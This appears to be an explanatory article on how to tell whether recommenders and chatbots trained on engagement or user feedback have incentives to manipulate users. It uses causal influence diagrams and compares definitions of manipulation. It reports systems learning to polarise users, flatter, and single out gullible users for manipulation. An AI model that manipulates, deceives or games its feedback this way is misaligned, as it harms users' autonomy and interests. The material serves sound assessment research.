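# Incentive-based definitions of manipulation: how to tell whether an AI system is optimised to change its users

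## What an incentive to influence users is

An AI system has an incentive to influence its users when changing what they believe, want or do would raise the score developers use to train or select it. The idea applies mainly to recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees next, and chatbots, which reply to what a person types. Developers improve both using measures based largely on people's reactions, such as clicks, minutes watched, thumbs up or the approval of paid raters. Those reactions depend on both the quality of the product and the people reacting, whom the product can change.

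Some researchers therefore begin their account of AI manipulation with the incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats it as one of four possible parts of a definition, along with intent, covertness and harm. An incentive has a practical advantage over the other three because an assessor can often look for it in how a system learns, before the system has harmed anyone.

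### Training on a score

Each time a person opens a video app, the recommender picks a short list of videos, the person watches one or none of them, and the site records the result. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving such a system by trial and error. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) applies its terms to recommenders. The state is the current user and their history on the site. An action is the item or items the system shows, the reward is the user's feedback on them, and the transition is how the recommendation affects the state. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that brought a high reward.

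How far ahead the rewards count is the horizon. A common way to set it is to score an action at time t by the sum

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and engineers call the system myopic. With γ close to 1, a click next week counts for almost as much as a click now. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, according to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but a growing number optimise long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning. Other recommenders do without reinforcement learning altogether: they learn to predict what a person will click, and the score is the accuracy of the prediction.

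Chatbots go through the same kind of training, but only after other stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Developers take a base model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover things like whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

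Paid annotators who follow written guidelines have traditionally done much of the rating, but ordinary users are cheaper and more plentiful. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users attach to roughly one message in a thousand. They trained a smaller model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, then used that estimate as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on hearts.

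### Two ways to raise the score

A higher score does not always mean a better product. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Changing users in this way is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, the paper's term for a change that a system's own outputs cause in the data it later receives. The term covers changes in who uses the service as well as changes in what each user likes.

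Suppose half the readers of a news site are partisans, whose clicks the system predicts correctly 90% of the time, and half are moderates, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 75%. If the site fills its front page with inflammatory stories until the moderates leave, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the system predicts no individual reader's clicks better than before. Krueger and colleagues regard this kind of gain in news recommendation as a form of cheating. The designers set accuracy as the goal but did not specify how the system should achieve it.

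Stuart Russell had already stated the worry in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Russell counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but the argument about incentives can't support that much bigger claim. It establishes that an algorithm can gain clicks by changing users, but a feed full of extreme politics might equally come about because such posts already get clicks from people as they are. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the degree of undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences in practice had yet to be measured.

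The same paper models the value of a user's engagement with an item as the product u·x, where u is a list of numbers representing the user's preferences and x is a list representing the item's features. A recommender can increase this product by choosing an x that fits the user's current u. If its choices also affect later preferences, it can increase future products by changing u. Some preferences produce more engagement than others, either because the site has more content that matches them or because they are stronger. The usual engagement score doesn't measure changes in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote a person's preferences would still score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

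Scores also rise when a model exploits a flaw in the measure, which an assessor should distinguish from influence on users. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on hearts began to say goodbye too often. The share of its replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% in the version without the heart reward to 2.8% in the version with the most. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Saying goodbye too early does not serve users better, but it does not show that their beliefs or tastes have changed either. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a similar problem on X, where the "For You" feed treats outrage as interest. Better measurement can fix such flaws, but it does not remove the incentive to influence users, because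 even a perfect measure of satisfaction would rise if people became easier to satisfy.

### Present, revealed and pursued

That a payoff exists does not mean that a system will learn to collect it. Krueger and colleagues use three terms to keep the steps apart:

- An incentive for a behaviour is **present** to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance.
- It is **revealed** to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given sufficient capacity and training experience. Otherwise it is **hidden**.
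- It is **pursued** if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

Their own example is a recommender that gains by driving some users away, as on the news site above. The incentive exists there because moderates are harder to predict than partisans. Suppose the recommender is myopic, and training adjusts it only according to whether each prediction was right for the current reader. If moderates leave next month, that doesn't affect any adjustment, so the incentive stays hidden even though it is as large as before.

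Now the developers train twenty copies of the recommender, each with its own pool of readers, and periodically replace the weakest copies with duplicates of the strongest. A copy that happened to repel its moderates has an easier audience and a better score, so the developers keep and duplicate it. The score is still accuracy and each copy is still myopic, but selection among the copies has revealed the incentive. The recommenders may still never pursue it, because working out which stories repel moderates may be too hard for them, or something else may improve accuracy more.

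The difference between revealed and pursued incentives matters most to anyone testing a finished system. If a system doesn't influence its users, its training may have hidden the incentive to do so, or the system may have been too small or had too little data to learn to act on it. In the second case, a larger model trained the same way could influence its users. Hidden incentives are also risky because a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure can reveal them, and the developers may not know they exist.

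The developers wanted accurate predictions and did not intend to drive moderates away. The recommender can do this without a plan or any concept of a moderate. The incentive is a property of the training setup, which includes the score, the learning algorithm, the data and the way developers choose among versions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* therefore argues for examining the whole setup, since the objective alone will often not be enough to identify the incentive. It also holds that designers are responsible for the safety of what they build, whether or not they intended its effects.

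An incentive to influence people is not always a fault. A tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve students' results has an incentive to change what they believe about mathematics, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

### What makes the incentive stronger

A system's incentive to influence users depends first on its power to do so. If its outputs hardly affect anyone, changing users is impossible or loses more reward than it gains, so the incentive is weak or absent. If influencing people is easy, the incentive will often exist, because the reward usually depends in some way on what people do.

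A longer horizon adds to the incentive to influence users. Suppose a cookery video always gives a viewer 0.6 units of engagement. A political rant gives 0.5 at first, but each one the viewer watches raises the value of the next by 0.1, up to a ceiling of 0.9. A myopic recommender compares 0.6 with 0.5 and always shows cookery. Over three rounds the two options tie at 1.8. Over ten rounds cookery yields 6.0 and rants yield 8.0, so a system that counts ten rounds does better by giving up a little engagement now to build a taste that yields more later. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues notes that large platforms were considering long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait, but that the switch opens the way to slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

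But a short horizon does not guarantee safety. If the viewer had started with a value of 0.7 for rants, the myopic recommender would have shown rants from the first day, and the viewer's taste for them would still have grown as a by-product. Krueger and colleagues make the general point that removing or hiding an incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting the behaviour. Some influence is also rewarded immediately; for example, a flattering reply can get a thumbs up within seconds.

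The third factor is what the system knows about the individual user, which matters a good deal for chatbots. A trick that works on a few users and annoys the rest lowers the system's average score if it is used on everyone, but raises the score if the system can identify those few and use it only on them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls a user gameable if harmful means can bring that user to give positive feedback. In its experiments, chatbots learned to single out gameable users even when these made up only 2% of the population, and behaved properly with the others. The users were simulated, and the background text for each gameable user hinted that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It is uncertain whether real conversations offer such clear cues. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew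 a ChatGPT update for excessive flattery. It reported that stored memories of the user made the problem worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Manipulation learned from human text

Chatbots can also learn manipulative behaviour without being rewarded for influencing anyone. A base model learns by imitating human writing, which includes many examples of manipulation, from novels to internet forums. A model that imitates this writing well can produce a guilt trip or a high-pressure sales pitch when the prompt calls for one. Training rewards this only in the loose sense that imitating a manipulative passage accurately improves the model's score, which does not depend on how the text affects readers.

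A manipulative reply from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of an incentive to influence users, since the model may have learned it by imitating its training text. Comparing the model before and after training on feedback is more informative. A tendency that was present beforehand cannot have come from the feedback, but one that grows during this training may well have. Imitation and feedback can also combine, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces, and imitation leads it to produce some manipulative ones. Manipulative material is hard to filter out of the training text because it is often subtle.

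### The order of an assessment

An assessor must first decide what counts as manipulation, because the tutoring program and the news site both influence people to improve a score, but only one of them is a worry. The assessor then checks whether the incentive is present, for example with a causal influence diagram, a graph of the system's decisions, its reward and the variables that connect them. If the incentive is present, the next step is to test whether the system can discover it during training. Krueger and colleagues built unit tests for this, tiny artificial environments in which a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training reveals. The assessor also checks whether the trained system acts on the incentive with its users. If the developers have applied a remedy, the assessor must check again whether the incentive is present and whether the system can discover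 it during training, since both may still be true of a system that has stopped misbehaving.

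## Choosing the definition of manipulation to test for

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the definition an assessor chooses determines what the assessor looks for. An assessor who defines it as hidden influence would check what users know about the system, while one who defines it as a kind of pressure would check how hard the system makes it to refuse. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions to searchlights, which light up some cases and leave others in the dark. The choice also affects remedies, since a disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

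### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot to cancel her subscription, and the company scores the chatbot on how many customers stay. The chatbot could raise its score in several ways. It could truthfully point out that she used the service on twenty days last month. It could lie that cancelling will delete her photos, or make her feel guilty about letting the team down. It could also refuse to process the cancellation, or make the button for staying bigger than the button for leaving.

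*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms used in Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 3 Pro model. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion, like the remark about the twenty days, offers facts and reasons and leaves the person to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, as the guilt trip does. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs, such as the one about the photos. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging changes how the options are arranged.

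*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) gives a more exact definition of deception, adapted from research on animal signals. A system deceives a person if the person registers some signal Y from it, the person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is false. In the example, Y is the warning and X is the loss of the photos. Withholding a signal can also be deceptive, because Kenton and colleagues want AI systems to cooperate with people. White lies count too, since the definition doesn't require the falsehood to harm the person. A guilt trip can work without a false claim, so it needs a separate definition.

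Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Kenton and colleagues include threats, although threats come close to coercion. Nudges are even harder to classify. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, some defenders of nudges hold that deliberate framing isn't manipulative, because it is often impossible to describe a choice without pushing people one way or the other. That defence works less well for a system that tries both wordings on thousands of patients and keeps the one that persuades more of them to have the operation.

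### The four components

Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that definitions of manipulation differ in how they treat incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Requiring any one of these excludes some cases and gives the assessor more to establish.

Requiring an incentive rules out influence that does nothing for the system's score. Kenton and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of manipulation. On their account, a language agent manipulates a person if the person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, for any of these reasons:

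- the agent has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the agent imposes a cost on the person for not doing what it says.

Benefit can mean a higher reward. Kenton and colleagues call a chatbot's false statement an error if it doesn't increase the chatbot's reward. They find the distinction useful because developers control the reward and can remove the benefit, whereas errors have too many causes to eliminate them all. An assessor can check for an incentive before the system has any users, but needs to see the reward, the learning procedure and how users' reactions feed into them. The check is harder if the trained system has learned a goal that differs from the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that benefit could then mean progress towards the goal the system appears to pursue in situations unlike its training.

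Requiring intent rules out side effects, such as when a very tall man intimidates people without trying to. The philosopher Robert Noggle's influential account requires the manipulator to intend to trick someone into a false belief or an inappropriate desire or emotion. A scammer who poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money fits this account, and investigators can often prove intent from the scammer's messages and plans. It is much less clear that AI systems have intentions, so assessors have to rely on signs in behaviour, such as whether a system changes its tactics when the old ones stop working. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving intent out of their definition.

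In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation mainly by its covertness, as influence that its target isn't, or couldn't easily be, aware of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse. Requiring covertness separates manipulation from open argument and open threats. But an assessor has to decide what must be hidden, such as the purpose of the influence, the psychological mechanism or the fact that a machine wrote the message. The assessor then has to ask users what they thought the system was doing and compare their answers with what it was actually doing, which, with a recommender, even the developers may not know.

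Klenk argues that covertness is a poor guide to manipulation. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies may manipulate buyers who know exactly what the smell is for. Customers also usually notice the trap when a subscription is easy to start but exhausting to cancel. And many mental processes that people never notice are harmless. Klenk also has a moral objection. If manipulation stops being manipulation once people notice it, the obvious remedy is to train the victims to be more alert, when it would be fairer to regulate whoever is influencing them.

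Harm, the last component, would distinguish the tutoring program from the news site that drives away its moderates. The philosopher Anne Barnhill adds a version of it to Noggle's idea of trickery, saying that the faulty mental state typically isn't in the person's best interests. But someone has to decide what those interests are. An assessor also needs a baseline for how the person's beliefs or preferences would have developed without the system, to tell whether the system made them worse.

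Akbulut and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and the researchers define manipulation so that it always causes this harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes and prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Testers can't wait for such harm to occur, because before release they can reliably observe only the model's behaviour, and it would be unethical to inflict serious harm on people in an experiment.

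In the Google DeepMind studies, which had 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative tactics (process harm) did not consistently predict how much people changed (outcome harm), so testers can't rely on counting tactics instead of running experiments on people. The studies also show that a definition can require distinctions that the available measurements can't make. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because a participant who changed their mind may have responded to a manipulative tactic or to a good argument.

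### The definition in the 2023 preprint

Carroll and colleagues combined three of the four components into a definition, leaving out harm. In the abstract of their preprint, they call a system manipulative when it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to alter a person or another agent intentionally and covertly. They argued for this definition in March 2023, and it was still in the abstract on the preprint server when they last revised the entry, on 30 October 2023. The version published at a conference that year omits the definition. It keeps the four components but doesn't settle on a way to combine them. Anyone who quotes the definition should therefore attribute it to the preprint.

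The words "as if" let an assessor apply the definition without deciding whether a machine can have intentions. A program that looks up a stored reply to every possible message plans nothing, but if its replies are the ones a scheming salesman would give, it treats customers the same way, and both count as manipulative. Failed attempts also count, because the definition doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

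But the same words could make the definition empty, because any behaviour fits some objective. Any system acts as if it were pursuing a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The definition therefore needs to restrict which objectives count. A reasonable restriction is that the objective must be short to state and must predict the system's choices in new situations better than an innocent alternative does. For example, suppose a recommender shows political rants to viewers whose tastes can change, even though the rants perform worse at first, but doesn't show them to viewers whose tastes are fixed. The objective "build a taste for rants" predicts this pattern, while the innocent objective "show people what they already like" does not.

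### Cases that strain the incentive component

Carroll and colleagues argue in the preprint that an incentive isn't necessary for manipulation. They imagine an untrained neural network, its numbers set at random, that by coincidence sends exactly the messages a skilled manipulator would send. No training has rewarded the network for anything, so no incentive explains the messages, but they would affect readers in the same way. Nobody will meet such a network in practice, but chatbots that learned guilt trips by imitating human writing raise the same problem. An assessor who looked only for an incentive to influence users would pass these chatbots.

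An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation either. If a news recommender would gain from driving away its moderate readers but never learns to, it would be odd to call it manipulative, since it hasn't influenced anyone or tried to. The incentive still matters to the developers, but an assessor should report it as a fault in the training setup rather than as misconduct by the system.

The tutoring program poses the opposite problem, because it has an incentive to influence people, as does every useful teacher. One option is to add covertness or harm to the definition, but that brings back the difficulty of measuring them. Another is to accept the breadth, flag every incentive to influence people, and then sort out which cases need fixing. Klenk attributes similar reasoning to Kenton and colleagues, who admit that their definition may be too broad. A definition that covers more cases leads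 to a safer design.

Klenk objects that such a definition obscures what manipulation is and burdens designers with too many requirements. The objection is strong if a flagged system is presumed guilty, but much weaker if a flag only leads to a closer look, which even the tutor deserves. If the tutor is scored on how students perform on an independent exam, the easiest way to raise the score may be to teach them. If it is scored on students' own ratings of how much they learned, it can also do well by setting easy exercises and praising the results. Both scores create an incentive to change students' beliefs, but a reviewer would want to change only the second score. The broad definition leads the reviewer to ask about both but can't show which one is a problem, so a review that stopped at the flags would find little more than that the product affects people.

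The definitions can disagree about cases where people ask to be influenced. A smoker might tell a chatbot to frighten her off cigarettes by any means that work. If the chatbot gets a high rating for succeeding, it has an incentive to change her, and fear may well bypass her deliberation. The chatbot would then be manipulative under Kenton and colleagues' conditions. It probably wouldn't be under the preprint's definition, because she knows what it is doing and why. Kenton and colleagues mention a related dispute about graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may bypass rational decision-making but aren't obviously manipulation.

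Her request is a good reason to treat the case differently, but consent has limits. She agreed to be frightened about smoking, but that doesn't cover a chatbot keeping her anxious so that she comes back every day. Consent is also weak evidence when the system may have produced it. Klenk describes an AI system that persuades its users that covert influence and tricks are legitimate forms of persuasion. Such users would say they had no complaint. An assessor should therefore check what the person agreed to, whether the agreement covered the means as well as the goal, and whether it came before the influence.

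Some test designers respond to all these cases by giving up on a single set of conditions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) presents a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, whose features include hidden intent, the exploitation of weaknesses and the targeting of individuals. An act can count as manipulation without having every feature. This suits testers who have to label many conversations, but Klenk points out that if one item in an "any of these" definition includes innocent cases, the whole definition does too. Two systems can also get the same label for reasons that call for different remedies.

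### Function and indifference

Definitions of manipulation that require intent work poorly for AI systems, but definitions without it can cover far too much. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Pepp et al., 2024) illustrates both problems. In its example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos that people will find interesting, and measures interest by viewing time. After training, the algorithm shows users extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because people watch the propaganda whether it attracts or appals them. This looks like manipulation even though the engineer never intended it, which suggests that bypassing a person's reason may be enough for influence to count as manipulation.

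Pepp and colleagues' second case shows why bypassing someone's reason isn't enough for manipulation. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reason but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues call behaviour manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the explanation for why the behaviour exists. The stranger doesn't meet the second condition, because they would look the same whatever the effect on Daniel. The algorithm does, because it shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching more than they would rationally choose to.

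This is close to an incentive test, because training often provides the explanation. The algorithm tried various videos, some of them held people's attention, and the updates made those videos more likely. If a system learned to influence people because training rewarded the influence, it has a pursued incentive, and the influence also has a function in Pepp and colleagues' sense. The two tests disagree about the untrained network. An "as if" definition can class it as manipulative, but its effect on readers doesn't explain why it sends its messages. They also disagree about the tutor, which has an incentive to change beliefs but doesn't bypass anyone's reason if it teaches by explanation. Chatbots that picked up guilt trips from human text are hard to classify. No reward for influencing readers directly explains the behaviour, but the people who wrote the original guilt trips presumably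 used them because they work.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal and whose means are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the person. To reveal reasons is to show people why they have reason to do, believe, want or feel something. A fraudster, for example, wants his victim's money and would use the truth if it worked better. The aim can be a system's function rather than anyone's intention. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people engaged, and whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch it plays no part in the choice.

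This definition also largely agrees with an incentive test. An engagement score contains no term for good reasons, so a system trained on it alone will be indifferent to them. Klenk treated chatbots trained to influence their users as a future possibility, but the chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on "Love" reactions already comes close, since part of its reward depended on how users responded. Its other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, make the verdict less certain. If a reply scored highly partly because it explained something well, revealing reasons may be part of why the chatbot gave it.

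The disagreement is clearest when someone persuades people with good arguments but from the wrong motive. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound reasons only because she thinks they will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still acting manipulatively. Akbulut and colleagues would be more likely to call her arguments rational persuasion, and Pepp and colleagues' conditions exclude her because she doesn't bypass anyone's reason. Chatbots could behave similarly. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that Akbulut and colleagues cite, the factual richness of a model's replies was one of the main things that made them persuasive, while personalisation had only small effects. A model rewarded for changing minds might therefore learn to give a lot of facts. An incentive test and Klenk's test would both flag it, but a tester who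 looked for manipulative tactics might find none.

Klenk's account can also classify a system as manipulative when an incentive test would not. A myopic recommender that shows people what they already enjoy may have no incentive to change their tastes, but it still chooses videos without regard to reasons. Klenk accepts that the account might make all generative AI manipulative, which would not help anyone separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. He suggests a test that might narrow it, which compares the actual output with what the system would have shown this user if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treats a difference as a sign of indifference. The test requires specifying what an output that reveals reasons looks like, and it is hard to see what that would be for a music playlist. For now, the account is more useful for explaining why a score based on engagement is worrying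 than for deciding individual cases.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

Assessors can reasonably choose different definitions if they report which one they used. A design review happens early, when the developers can still easily change the score and nobody has accused the system of anything. False alarms do little harm at that stage, so a broad definition based on incentive works well. The review also needs a separate check for tactics learned from human text, because an incentive to influence users doesn't explain them.

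Someone testing a finished model needs a definition based on behaviour. The most workable one available defines manipulation as circumventing a person's reasoning, although labelling still requires judgement. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. If the tester also wants to know whether feedback training caused the behaviour, the function account shows that they should compare versions of the model with and without that training. A legal complaint has to follow the wording of the law, which may require harm to actual people. An incentive can support such a complaint by showing that the company stood to gain, but it can't replace evidence of what happened to the users.

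| Purpose | Definition that suits it | Evidence it demands | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Any influence on users that would raise the training score, with a second step to sort the flagged cases | The score, the learning procedure, the data and the way developers choose among versions | Flags useful influence, such as teaching, and misses tactics learned by imitation |
| Model testing | Influence that circumvents a person's reasoning, as in Akbulut and colleagues; to find the cause, add the function account of Pepp and colleagues | Conversations and labels for the tactics in them; for the cause, versions of the model with and without feedback training | Misses persuasion by selected facts and changes too slow to appear in a test |
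| Legal complaint | The conditions in the relevant law, often including harm | What the system did to particular people, what they knew, a baseline for comparison and the company's records | Misses failed attempts and small harms spread over many people |

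## Drawing the causal diagram and reading the incentive from it

A design reviewer can do much of the search for an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has made it good at earning its reward. The method doesn't require access to the trained network, but it assumes that the system is capable enough to find out which actions earn reward.

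### Drawing the diagram

The reviewer begins by listing the nodes, which come in three types:

- **Decision nodes** are the choices the system makes.
- **Utility nodes** are the rewards that training maximises.
- **Chance nodes** are all the other variables that matter, such as the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues call them structure nodes.

In the main example, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The three chance nodes are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts.

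Next come the arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each time. This is why the user's opinions appear twice. The arrows in the example are:

- original opinions → model of opinions → posts
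- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

The reviewer then follows the arrows from the decision and looks for a route to the utility that passes through something about the user. Posts → influenced opinions → clicks is one such route, so the recommender may have an incentive to influence opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could bring more clicks later. No such route passes through the original opinions, because the recommender cannot change what the user thought beforehand.

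### What the path means

This kind of incentive is formally called an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the variable is a means of getting reward. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, a "what if" inside another "what if". Let U be the total reward, X the variable of interest, such as the user's opinions, and d an action the system could have taken instead of the one it chose. Then X(d) is the value X would have had under d, and U(X(d)) is the reward if X had that value while everything else followed from the action the system actually took.

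*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains this by imagining two copies of the system's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone changes the expected reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the fullest statement of the condition. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation c that can actually arise and some alternative action d such that

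E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

where E[… | c] is the expected value in situation c when the system follows that policy.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. The "only if" half has a short proof. Without such a path, either the decision doesn't affect X, so X(d) is the same as X, or X doesn't affect the reward, so changing X makes no difference. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal.

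The other half works by building an example from any diagram with a path through X. Every variable is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the one before it, and all the other nodes are 0. The system earns 1 by choosing 1, but would earn 0 if X had the value that choosing 0 gives it. The system therefore has an incentive to influence X in at least one world that fits the diagram, though the product may not be in that world. So a missing path rules out the incentive if the diagram is right, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

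### A recommender that acts twice

In an invented example, a recommender shows a reader two items in turn and earns a point for each click. The first item can be balanced or polarising. She clicks the balanced item with probability 0.6, and it doesn't change her tastes. She clicks the polarising item with probability 0.5, but seeing it changes her tastes whether or not she clicks. A fixed rule chooses the second item, which she clicks with probability 0.6 if her tastes are unchanged and 0.9 if they have changed.

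| First item | First click | Second click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Polarising | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Polarising, with her tastes held at their unchanged value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A recommender that counts both clicks does best by polarising her. The last row shows the nested counterfactual, in which the recommender shows the polarising item but her tastes are what they would have been after the balanced one. The total falls from 1.4 to 1.1, so 0.3 of the polarising item's reward comes from changing her tastes. Comparing the two items directly gives a difference of only 0.2, because the polarising item earns 0.1 less on the first click.

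A myopic recommender would show the balanced item, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. It gets no reward from the second click, so in its diagram that click is an ordinary chance node, and the path through her tastes no longer ends in a reward. Between these two cases, the choice depends on the discount factor γ. The polarising item wins if 0.5 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which is true when γ is above one third.

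The formal definition can be met even when the best policy is to leave the user alone. Suppose she clicks the polarising item with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. Showing it then earns a total of 1.1, so the best policy is to show the balanced item, which earns 1.2 and leaves her tastes unchanged. But if the recommender could show the balanced item and still get the changed tastes, it would earn 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The two sides of the formula differ, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on her tastes. The formula would also hold if the changed tastes led to fewer clicks, in which case the recommender would gain by keeping her tastes as they were. An assessor who finds an instrumental control incentive must still work out whether any action the system can take gains more through the user than it loses elsewhere.

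### Value of control and response incentives

Value of control and response incentives are easy to confuse with control incentives. A variable has value of control if the system would get more reward by being able to set it at will. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. A system has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy changes its action when that variable changes. Designers may want such an incentive, for example to make a system respond to its shutdown button.

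| Concept | What it means | Path in the diagram | Opinions it applies to in the recommender example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of control | The system would earn more if it could set the variable freely | From the variable to the reward | Original and influenced |
| Instrumental control incentive | The system's action affects the reward by way of the variable | From the decision, through the variable, to the reward | Influenced only |
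| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to the variable | From the variable to the decision | Original only |

To check for value of control or a response incentive, the reviewer first deletes the arrows from observations that can't help the system choose. An observation can't help if it gives no further information about the reward once the system's action and its other observations are known.

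A recommender that shows cycling videos to cyclists is responding to their tastes, which is ordinary personalisation. It has a control incentive only if it can also get more reward by turning people into cyclists. Targeted manipulation involves both an incentive to respond to users and an incentive to control them. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots responded to signs that a user was gameable and gained reward by influencing that user.

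### Two diagrams of a media recommender

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used the method on recommenders for news and social media. In such systems the state is usually a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as how many articles of each type they clicked in the last hour, six hours and day. A simple diagram has these arrows at each time step t:

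- state(t) → recommendation(t), because the system observes the record
- state(t) and recommendation(t) → state(t+1)
- state(t) and state(t+1) → reward(t), because comparing the two records shows whether the recommendation succeeded

In the diagram, a recommendation affects the reward only through the click record. The designers want the system to improve that record, so the incentive looks harmless.

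Kasirzadeh and Evans call this diagram naive and illustrate the problem with two imaginary students, Alice and Bob. Both have just joined a platform, which recommended the same three articles on student politics to each of them, and both clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. The naive diagram implies that they are equally likely to, because their records are identical and it leaves out their interests, which also affect what they click on.

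The second diagram therefore adds a node θ for the user's hidden interests at each time, with an arrow θ(t) → state(t+1). It also has an arrow from recommendation(t) to θ(t+1), because what people read can change what interests them. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't claim to know how the change happens, only that it may. The new arrows create the path

recommendation(t) → θ(t+1) → state(t+2) → reward(t+1)

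which passes through the user's interests. The reward at the end arrives one step after the recommendation's own reward, so this path matters only to a system that looks ahead.

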